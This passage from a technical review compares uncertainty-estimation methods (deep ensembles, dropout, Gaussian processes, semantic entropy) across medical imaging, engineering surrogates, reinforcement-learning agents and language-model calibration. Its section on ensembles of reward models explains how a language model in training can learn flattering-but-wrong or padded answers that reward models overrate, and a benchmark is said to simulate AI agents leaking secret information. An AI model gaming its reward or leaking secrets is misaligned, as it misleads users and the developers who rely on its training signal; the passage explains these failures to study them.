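For the detection task, the unfamiliar retina photographs came from two cameras absent from the training data. Christensen and colleagues made the unfamiliar CT and MRI images by adding blur, noise or other distortions to ordinary test images. These are all covariate shifts, so a high score shows that the ensemble detected the change, not that it outlined the structures badly.

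Detection also required combining the uncertainty values of thousands of pixels into one score per image. In segmentation networks, uncertainty tends to be highest along the edge of a structure, and a large nodule has a long edge. A detector that averages uncertainty over the image can therefore flag large nodules as unfamiliar and pass small ones. Dividing the total uncertainty by the length of the edge worked best on the lung images, but the choice of scoring method mattered less for the other two collections.

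### Cross-validation models are not a deep ensemble

The popular segmentation package nnU-Net trains five networks by default, so many medical researchers already have several trained networks. It uses cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts, or folds, then trains each network on four of them and tests it on the fifth. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) checked how segmentation studies from 2020 to 2025 had built their ensembles. Of the ten studies that claimed to use a deep ensemble, seven had used networks from cross-validation.

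A cross-validation ensemble can look uncertain because one of its networks was trained without examples that the researchers had. Suppose that all the training examples of a rare tumour are in one fold. The four networks trained on that fold give a new case of this tumour a probability of 0.95, while the network trained without it gives 0.3. Disagreement is then about 0.27 bits. In a deep ensemble, all five networks would have trained on the rare cases and might all output 0.95, for a disagreement of 0.

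Kirscher and colleagues treat this as contamination of the epistemic estimate, but it arguably belongs there. Jiménez and colleagues count variation between training sets as a part of epistemic uncertainty that deep ensembles miss, and training the networks on different folds captures some of it. It captures too little, because any two of the five networks share three quarters of their training cases and so differ less than networks trained on independent data sets would.

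Kirscher and colleagues compared cross-validation ensembles with deep ensembles by training five networks for each on MRI scans, CT scans and retina photographs. The table gives results on familiar images, multiplied by 100, with the cross-validation ensemble first.

| Measure | MRI | CT | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the reference outline (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
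| Calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| Match with the specialists' disagreement (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |
| Average error when abstaining on the most uncertain cases (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |

The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three data sets, by a statistically significant margin. Kirscher and colleagues also say the deep ensembles detected failed segmentations better, but the differences in the last row are small and none is marked as significant. The cross-validation ensembles matched the specialists' disagreement slightly better on CT and retina images.

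The deep ensembles' better calibration could come from extra training data, since each of their members trained on all the data, while each cross-validation network trained on 80%. Training five networks on the same 80% with different random seeds would test this.

The differences were modest under distribution shift. On 23 CT scans of patients with cysts that distort the outline of an organ, the deep ensemble's calibration error was 1.5 points lower. On 95 retina photographs from a different eye centre, it was 4.3 points worse at ranking failures, but the 95% interval ran from 11.7 points worse to 0.3 points better. The unfamiliar MRI set had only four patients.

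### Cars, airfoils and crashes

Engineers train neural networks, called surrogates, to predict the output of slow physical simulations. A surrogate with a reliable warning could handle most designs and send only the doubtful ones to the full simulation. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, tested this at the chip company NVIDIA. (CAE stands for computer-aided engineering.)

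The main surrogate predicts the pressure and friction of air over the surface of a car. It was trained on 3,252 fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the tail. The test sets had 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot but a broadly similar rear, and 100 estates, whose rear is much blunter. The study compared concrete dropout with 20 passes, a deep ensemble of five networks, and a surrogate with a Gaussian process as its last layer. The first two columns of the table give the AUROC for separating each unfamiliar body style from fastbacks. The other two columns compare pressure on estates with pressure on fastbacks.

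| Method | Notchbacks | Estates | Rise in error, estates | Rise in uncertainty, estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.51 | 0.72 | 23.5% | 3.9% |
| Concrete dropout | 0.45 | 0.65 | 18.3% | 2.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.56 | 0.88 | 34.6% | 10.8% |

No method could tell notchbacks from fastbacks, but this did little harm because the pressure error was only 4% to 5% higher on notchbacks. The ensemble detected estates fairly well, but its uncertainty on them rose by much less than its error. A detector can therefore rank designs correctly and still understate the surrogate's error on unfamiliar ones.

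Before recalibration, the 95% intervals on fastbacks contained the true value 90% of the time for the Gaussian process, 68% for the ensemble and 51% for dropout. Multiplying the standard deviations by constants fitted on 100 other fastbacks brought all three to about 95%. With the same constants, coverage on estates was 91% for the Gaussian process, 93% for dropout and 95% for the ensemble. The ensemble's coverage stayed at about 95% although its pressure error rose by a third, partly because coverage is averaged over pressure and three components of friction, and the friction errors rose less.

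The Gaussian process had good initial coverage because it learned a noise term alongside the epistemic one. Its epistemic standard deviation was only about a tenth of the total standard deviation. These simulations contain no noise, since the same car always gives the same result. Tangsali and colleagues point out that the noise term instead measures what the surrogate fails to reproduce. Jiménez and colleagues had found the same effect in their artificial data.

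A second surrogate, which predicted the flow around airfoils, was trained on angles to the wind between about −2.5° and 12.5°. Tangsali and colleagues tested it at angles up to 2.5° outside that range. This time they did not include an ensemble. The Gaussian process's epistemic estimate detected the unfamiliar angles with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for dropout. But after recalibration on familiar angles, the typical error at unfamiliar angles was 4.7 times the stated standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout.

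Dropout's smaller factor does not count in its favour. Its calibration worsened less under the shift partly because its predictions were already poor and had less room to get worse. Its relative error was 0.18 on familiar angles and 0.19 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for a plain network.

The third surrogate predicted how a car body deforms in a crash as engineers vary the thickness of 33 parts. All the test designs were within the range of the training designs, so none was unfamiliar in the usual sense. In two of the seven test crashes, the motion was mostly rebound, and the Gaussian process's error was 3.5 times its error on the other five, but its uncertainty was the same for both groups. Dropout's error was 1.8 times as large on the rebound crashes, and its uncertainty was about 10% lower. Coverage over all seven crashes was 93% for the recalibrated Gaussian process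 and 98% for recalibrated dropout, which did not reveal the problem in the two rebound crashes. Seven crashes are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### From a field of values to one number

Engineers usually base decisions on a total, such as a car's drag, which adds up pressure and friction over the whole surface. The uncertainty of a sum depends on whether the errors at different points are related. If each of $N$ points has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the sum is

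$$\sigma\sqrt{N} ,$$

because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. If all the errors rise and fall together, it is $\sigma N$. With 10,000 points, the second value is a hundred times the first.

Tangsali and colleagues computed the uncertainty in drag in two ways. The first treated points on the car as independent, and the second calculated drag separately from each complete prediction by a network in the ensemble or a dropout pass. The second method gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times larger for the ensemble, but only about 1.1 times larger for dropout. One ensemble member may predict a higher pressure than another over a whole region of the car, and a point-by-point estimate loses this information.

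Neither calculation predicted well which cars had the largest drag errors. Tangsali and colleagues note that if a surrogate overestimates every car's drag by the same amount, no uncertainty score that varies from car to car can capture this error.

### Three increasingly severe shifts in a flow simulation

Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied a surrogate for the part of a fluid simulation that tracks individual molecules in a small box, which requires the most computation. In the surrogate, an autoencoder compresses the velocities in the box into a short code and can expand it back into velocities. A recurrent network predicts the next code from the previous ones.

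The training data came from a flow past a cylinder, which sheds a regular trail of vortices. The researchers tested three shifts, in increasing order of severity:

- the same flow, but far from the training region, where the vortices have weakened;
- Couette flow, a steady flow between two plates in which velocity changes linearly from one plate to the other;
- random numbers in a similar range, with no physical meaning.

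The table gives AUROC for the autoencoder alone. The ensemble had six members.

| Method | Weakened vortices | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Evidential network | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Dropout | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.49 | near 0 | 0.68 |

The ensemble and the Gaussian process responded to all three shifts. Dropout barely responded even to random numbers, but Ebert and colleagues had set its rate at only 0.001 because that rate did not reduce accuracy. As in Caldeira and Nord's experiment, such a low rate leaves little difference between passes, so the result is weak evidence about dropout at ordinary rates.

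The Laplace approximation gave lower uncertainty for almost every sample of Couette flow than for the familiar flow. Couette flow is smoother and simpler than a trail of vortices, and a network may well be able to reconstruct it without having trained on it. Ebert and colleagues warn that the Gaussian process has the opposite fault and can flag flows that the surrogate would handle well. An engineer deciding when to return to the full simulation needs a score that follows the surrogate's error, and AUROC doesn't measure how closely a score does so.

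Ebert and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's settings by searching for those that best separated familiar flows from the unfamiliar test sets. In practice, nobody would have the unfamiliar flows in advance, so the Gaussian process could fall short of its perfect AUROC on a new kind of shift.

Adding the recurrent network reversed the ranking. The ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.54 on weakened vortices, 0.57 on Couette flow and 0.72 on random numbers, while the evidential network's rose to at least 0.96 on all three. The likely cause is that each autoencoder learns its own code, but all the recurrent networks in the ensemble had trained on the codes of a single autoencoder. A recurrent network paired with a different autoencoder therefore receives codes unlike those it trained on. The members then disagree about familiar flows too, so their disagreement no longer indicates an unfamiliar one.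 Ebert and colleagues expect that training each pair together would fix this. The failure is weak evidence about ensembles in general, but the mistake is easy to make in a system built from several networks.

### Agents in altered environments

A reinforcement-learning agent that could recognise an unfamiliar situation could hand control to a person, and Sedlmeier and colleagues had this use in mind for their grid experiment. Throughout training, bootstrap ensembles gave higher uncertainty for the reversed task than for the training task. Both kinds of dropout sometimes gave higher uncertainty for the training task.

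The success of those ensembles is somewhat surprising because their ten members shared both hidden layers and had only separate output layers. Hofman and colleagues tested an image classifier whose members shared everything except the last layer, and its AUROC was no better than chance. In the grid agent's ensemble, by contrast, each member trained on its own random fifth of the data, which may have supplied the variety that random starting weights did not. The measurements are averages over 30 runs, so they don't show that the agent could judge a single situation.

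*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) extended the comparison to three standard tasks for an agent: balancing a pole on a moving cart (cartpole), swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there (pendulum), and playing a video game from the screen image (pong).

1. Train an agent on the ordinary version of the task.
2. Change the physics, for instance by multiplying gravity by up to 20, or corrupt the screen image with noise or blur.
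3. Keep the altered versions in which the agent fails.
4. Measure how well its uncertainty separates the situations in these versions from ordinary ones.

They compared an ensemble with dropout and with DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of random units. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the AUROC over five trials for some of the altered versions.

| Task and change | Method | AUROC |
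|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole four times as long | Ensemble | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Cartpole, pole four times as long | DropConnect | 0.88 ± 0.09 |
| Cartpole, a quarter of the force | Dropout | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
| Pendulum, five times the mass | Dropout | 0.68 ± 0.03 |
| Pendulum, five times the mass | DropConnect | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| Pendulum, a tenth of the length | Ensemble | 0.60 ± 0.01 |

On cartpole, the ensemble did no better than DropConnect when both were tested on the same change. On pendulum, dropout has the highest figure, but Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro report its results for a heavier or longer pendulum or stronger gravity, and the ensemble's for a lighter or shorter one. These figures therefore don't establish which method is better. On pong, the ensemble was clearly better at detecting blur, with a best AUROC of 0.91 against 0.71 for DropConnect at the same severity. With heavy random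 noise, the two were almost equal. The pong comparison did not include dropout.

The failure in the grid experiment doesn't fully carry over to other tasks, since dropout detected some changes to cartpole and pendulum. Step 3 also makes the benchmark somewhat one-sided, because it tests whether uncertainty rises when the agent fails but leaves out altered versions that the agent can handle, where an alarm would be unnecessary.

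### Ensembles of reward models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. They train a reward model to predict human judgements of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model can learn to give more answers of that kind.

Developers can train several reward models and distrust answers on which the models disagree, for example by using the lowest score instead of the average. Suppose three reward models score three answers from 0 to 10.

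| Answer | True quality | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 7 | 7, 7, 6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Flattering but wrong | 3 | 9, 9, 3 | 7.0 | 3 |
| Long and padded | 3 | 9, 9, 8 | 8.7 | 8 |

Using the lowest of the three reward models' scores ranks the correct answer above the flattering one, while using the average does not. It doesn't help with the padded answer, because all three models overrate length. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models would have the same limitation.

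Errors shared by the whole ensemble do more harm in language-model training than in medical imaging. A patient's scan doesn't change in response to the classifier, so it will trigger a shared error only by chance. Training a language model, however, is a search for answers with high scores. If training maximizes the lowest score in the ensemble, it moves away from answers that only some of the reward models overrate and towards answers that all of them overrate. Low disagreement at the end of training may therefore mean only that the language model has learned to produce answers that all the reward models overrate.

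An ensemble gives more protection when its members' errors are more independent. Experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that reward models pretrained separately would share fewer errors than those that start from the same pretrained language model. But separate pretraining wouldn't remove a bias in the human judgements, such as a preference for long answers.

### Costs, baselines and the best of five trials

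The methods differ in how much computation they need. For each new car, the surrogate of Tangsali and colleagues runs once with the Gaussian process, five times with the ensemble and 20 times with dropout. The ensemble also needs five training runs instead of one. They also measured how quickly the remaining pressure error falls if engineers send the most uncertain cars to the full simulation. All three methods helped, but only modestly. Of the three methods, the Gaussian process ranked the cars best for fastbacks and worst for estates, although several of the differences were within the margin of error.

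The cause of a result is harder to identify in such studies because the methods also differ in their settings. The dropout rate was 0.001 in the molecular simulation, 0.05 for ordinary dropout in the grid experiment and 0.2 in the segmentation study, while the car surrogate learned its own rates. Dropout may therefore perform poorly because of the rate used, or a competing method may perform well because it was tuned more carefully.

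The choice of which trials to report can also change a comparison. In the main text of their benchmark, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro report the best of five trials for each method, and they put the averages in an appendix. On cartpole with gravity at eight times its normal strength, DropConnect's best AUROC was 0.992, but its average was 0.824. If results are normally distributed, the best of five trials will on average exceed the mean by about 1.16 standard deviations. DropConnect's standard deviation here was 0.112, so picking the best trial should add about 0.13 on average. Reporting only the best trial therefore favours the methods whose results vary most, although someone deploying a detector needs it to work on the first attempt.

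## Confidence and unfamiliar questions in language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it uses a softmax to assign a probability to every token that could come next, so each step is a classification. But an answer usually takes many steps, and there are far too many possible answers to list, many of which mean the same thing. Researchers therefore need a way to turn the probabilities of single tokens into an uncertainty estimate for the whole answer.

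### What can serve as an uncertainty estimate

The most direct estimate is the probability of the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. This product falls quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 30-token answer only 0.04. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, correct for length by averaging the token log probabilities instead of adding them, which they say has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. The probability also depends on wording. A model that always answers that the capital of France is Paris may still divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

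A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, even if the developer doesn't release token probabilities. However, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that this number may partly reflect how the prompt is phrased or how the model follows instructions.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers agree. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Probes avoid this repetition. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a language model's internal activations, such as whether its answer will be correct. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict how much sampled answers would differ in meaning, which removes the need to sample them for each new question.

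The closest counterpart to a deep ensemble would be several separately pretrained language models, which are very expensive to train. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) gives this kind of cost as the reason most researchers have turned to cheaper approximations. One is an ensemble of fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model, but the copies are likely to repeat that model's mistakes.

### Semantic entropy

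Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D". Their method measures entropy over the meanings of the answers.

1. Sample ten answers to the same question from one model, changing only the random seed.
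2. Take the first answer as the start of a group.
3. Compare each further answer with one member of every existing group. A second language model judges whether each of the two answers implies the other, given the question. If both do, put the new answer in that group. If it fits no group, start a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the probabilities are unavailable, use the share of the ten answers in each group.
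5. Compute the entropy of these group probabilities.

If seven of the ten answers mean G12C and three mean G12D, the simpler version in step 4 gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. Ten differently worded answers that all mean "Paris" give 0 bits, although entropy computed over the exact wordings would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. Small samples can miss rarer answers. An answer with a 5% probability will be absent from ten samples about 60% of the time.

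In the main test, Farquhar and colleagues used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 400 test questions from each of five sets. They sampled one more answer to each question at a low temperature, graded it, and measured how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
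| Probe | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true" when it is shown the sampled answers and asked whether one of them is true. Up to 20 graded examples in the prompt demonstrate the task. The probe got worse when its training questions came from a different data set than the test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training questions.

This test used LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for current models.

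### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining minimises log loss on the next token. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, this should favour calibrated token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They also fine-tuned a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite the paper as early evidence that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately.

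Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people may well prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the pretrained model's probabilities for answers to multiple-choice questions were close to calibrated, and that they were much less so after this stage. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite Kapoor and colleagues (2024) for the same kind of distortion. These results concern token probabilities, so the percentages a model writes when asked how confident it is need a separate test.

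### How well stated percentages match accuracy

Language models' stated confidence is too high on average, but the error depends heavily on the questions. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, but 79% of the answers were correct. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 59%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

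Psychologists have long known this pattern in people. It can arise whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. In the extreme case, a model that always states 70% confidence is overconfident by 30 points on questions where it is right 40% of the time, and underconfident by 20 points where it is right 90% of the time. Average overconfidence across several question sets therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions the researchers chose.

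Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model then guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability, so evaluators don't have to estimate it from a sample of outcomes.

| LifeEval, average over models | Reasoning models | Chat models |
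|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence when the best achievable probability falls by 10 points | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, guessed hardly any better than the chat models, but they gave much better estimates of how likely their guesses were to be right. On the hardest version (within one year), the average stated confidence across all the models was 34%, while the actual probability of being right was 10%.

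ConfidenceBench tested 15 models, including several from early 2026, three times each on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, had the worst score, 0.367. Despite its good score, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question.

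Newer models can still be badly overconfident on hard tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed those that had already been solved or were badly formulated, which left 87. The model's average probability for these was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its ECE was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every conjecture a probability of 50%.

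The model's probabilities were better at ranking the problems than at predicting how many it would settle. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had given a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes this could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The design may also exaggerate the overconfidence, because problems chosen for their high estimates will include many whose estimates were too high, even if the model's errors cancel out over all problems.

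*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on less extreme questions and found that they routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers in that range, while Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely. If nearly every answer has the same stated confidence, a user can't tell which ones to check, and recalibration can't rank them.

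Further training can make a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the original model's average confidence was 0.93 on right answers and 0.84 on wrong ones. After training for calibrated confidence, the share of answers that were right among those with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 rose from 24% to 78%, and the correlation between confidence and success rose from 0.18 to 0.52. The trained model still showed some overconfidence, as it was right on 38% of the 182 questions where its stated confidence was between 0.5 and 0.7.

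### Three situations behind the same score

Agreement among sampled answers can be high or low for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. The table gives invented examples, each with ten samples.

| Situation | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Name an animal that lives in the desert" | 4 camel, 3 scorpion, 2 fennec fox, 1 lizard | 1.85 bits | All right |
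| The function of a protein the model has no knowledge of | Four different functions, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.85 bits | At most one function is right |
| The birthplace of a poet, wrong in most of the training text | 10 times the same wrong town | 0 bits | All wrong |

No threshold on semantic entropy can accept the first case, where many different outputs would be acceptable, while rejecting the other two. Total entropy has the same limitation for images, but the first case is common with text because people often ask for an example, a summary or a piece of code.

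### Questions with several right answers

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this matters with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", has several, any of which is accepted. The third leaves out information needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the questions from an existing data set, and people checked and corrected them all.

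The study tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 but no reasoning models. It measured how much accuracy improves when the model abstains on its most uncertain answers, on a scale where ranking the answers randomly gives 0 and ranking them perfectly gives 1. The table gives averages over the five models. Semantic density combines token probabilities with agreement in meaning.

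| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |

All 16 scores got worse when questions had several right answers, because right answers then looked uncertain. If a model asked to name a desert animal divides its probability evenly among four valid answers, each gets only 0.25, even if the model knows a lot about deserts. Stated confidence worsened the most on average, though it stayed competitive for GPT-4.1 while dropping sharply for Llama 3.3 70B.

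*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why the same scores work so well on ordinary trivia questions. If only one answer is right, the model's regret under log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees high regret. With two possible answers, for instance, an entropy of at least 0.9 bits means that neither has a probability above about 0.68, so the regret is at least about 0.55 bits whichever is right.

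The guarantee doesn't hold when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues ask for one component of the fire triangle and estimate the true probabilities as 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities has an entropy of 1.58 bits and zero regret. A model that gives "heat" a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each has an entropy of only 0.16 bits but a regret of 2.75 bits. In general, no function of the model's probabilities can distinguish low regret from high regret, because regret also depends on the true probabilities, which can't be determined from the model's output.

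The tests used three language models, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. TriviaQA questions have one right answer each, while those in AmbigQA\* (2,553 questions) and MAQA\* (468 questions) can have several. The table gives the probability that a score correctly ranks two questions by their regret, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the six models.

| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA\* | MAQA\* |
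|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.65 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

On TriviaQA, disagreement among different language models was a strong signal, so ensembles can work for text as well as images. The same disagreement was useless on MAQA\*, and for the most ambiguous questions, several uncertainty scores even tended to be lower when regret was higher.

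This result is harsher than Goloburda and colleagues' result, although both teams built their questions from the MAQA data set and tested some of the same models. Much of the difference probably comes from what they count as an error. Goloburda and colleagues accept any right answer. Tomov and colleagues want the model's probabilities to match the true ones, so always answering "heat" counts as a large error, even though it would satisfy anyone who asked for one component. They estimate the true probabilities by counting how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. Such counts are a poor guide to which drug would suit a particular patient with type 2 diabetes, another of their examples. The near-chance results therefore show that the scores don't track this kind of error, but they are weaker evidence about whether the scores can identify wrong answers.

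### Underspecified questions

Semantic entropy can be too low when a question is missing information. Asked "Who won the championship in 2024?", a model may answer for one sport and name the same winner in ten samples. Goloburda and colleagues found that the models almost never asked for clarification, and that uncertainty scores were lower for these questions than for questions the models got wrong. Stated confidence was the best score for two of the five models on these questions, so some models' stated confidence can reflect a problem that doesn't appear in their samples.

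Input clarification, a technique included in the software package of Hofman and colleagues, tries to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. The system generates several more specific versions of the question, samples answers to each, and applies the entropy formula with the versions in place of ensemble members. Differences between the answers to different versions count as ambiguity, which is aleatoric, and the entropy that remains within each version counts as epistemic. If a model consistently names one team when the question specifies football and another when it specifies basketball, all of its uncertainty counts as ambiguity.

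*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects that the answers also depend on what the model has learned. Suppose the model has no information about either championship and draws from the same list of famous teams both times. The measured ambiguity is then zero because the answers don't differ between the versions, although the question is as unclear as before. The paper proposes measuring how many plausible interpretations a question has, without generating any answers. This would identify questions that need clarifying, but it wouldn't show whether the model could answer them once they were clarified.

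### The same wrong answer in every sample

Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is for arbitrary errors, not for misconceptions learned from the training text or systematic failures of reasoning. The last two kinds of error still count against the method in their tests, so an AUROC of 0.790 suggests that arbitrary errors made up a large share of the models' mistakes.

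Tomov and colleagues showed that a model's average log loss limits how often its confident answers can be wrong. Suppose every question has a single right answer, and on half of the questions the model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.99. When that answer is wrong, the log loss is at least 4.6. If the model's average log loss over all questions is 0.2, at most about 9% of the confident answers can be wrong, because more mistakes would push the average higher. If the average is 2, up to 87% could be wrong. Agreement among a model's sampled answers is therefore good evidence of correctness on questions like those the model usually gets right, and much weaker evidence on hard ones.

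Asking the model to check an answer may not help much either. In one test, Michael and colleagues gave models 2,000 ready-made answers, half of them deliberately false, and asked only how likely each was to be correct. The models were overconfident on this task too. A second model trained on different text may expose the error, but if the false statement is widespread, both models may have learned it, and then only an outside source can correct them.

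### What counts as unfamiliar

Researchers can test an image classifier on a class that was absent from its training data. Nobody outside the developer can do the same for most language models, because the training text is undisclosed and covers a large part of what people have written. Novelty is also harder to define for text. A question may be worded in a new way even though its answer appears thousands of times in the training text, and a model can also work out an answer that the training text doesn't contain.

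Some researchers therefore define unfamiliarity by what the model can answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether a model knows enough to answer a given question. It uses factual and mathematical questions with clear answers, and treats their ambiguity as negligible. *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) compares familiar and unfamiliar question sets, and defines familiar questions as those the model should know the answers to. These definitions are practical, but they make unfamiliarity hard to distinguish from difficulty.

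Tomov and colleagues used public text as a stand-in for the hidden training data. They counted facts in Wikipedia and checked the counts against two large public collections of training text, which gave similar proportions. The models' probabilities were closer to the estimated ones for facts with higher counts, so the counts partly reflect familiarity.

Another option is to choose obscure subjects. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They extracted 150 factual claims and labelled them true or false. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. Semantic entropy over these answers and the original claim detected false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) gave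 slightly better accuracy on the remaining claims only after users had discarded the most uncertain 20%. The results are encouraging for rare subjects, but they cover only one model and few people.

ConfidenceBench uses 50 questions that only someone who was there should be able to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models usually stated 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options. But they were correct far more often than that, so they were underconfident. They may have used clues in the options or knowledge of what such kiosks usually look like, so questions that their author considers unknowable may still be partly guessable.

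In principle, the training text contains no solution to an open problem. But six of the 100 conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose already had published solutions, and the model had listed five of those six as open.

Invented data offer the strongest guarantee that a question is unfamiliar to a model. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations of peer review, leaks of secret information by AI agents, and company defaults. Each simulation produces short memos that reveal only some of the facts behind an outcome. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing, whose exact probability of default is 12.3%. The models receive 25 other memos with their outcomes, then estimate the probability of the outcome for a new memo.

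Dai and colleagues can compute each model's regret under log loss without repeated labels because the true probabilities are known. Among 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest regret in peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two simulations. More examples helped a model called Jev in peer review and company defaults but made little difference for leaks. The benchmark measures how well a model learns new probabilities from examples, not whether it can detect that it lacks a fact.

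### How the grading rule changes the scores

Grading is simple when a classifier picks one class from a list. With a text answer, a person or another model has to judge whether it is right, and that judgment also affects the measured quality of the uncertainty estimate. Farquhar and colleagues used a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, for which the reference answer gave only the year. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The grouping step separated them because the year doesn't imply the exact date, so semantic entropy was high even though the answers didn't conflict.

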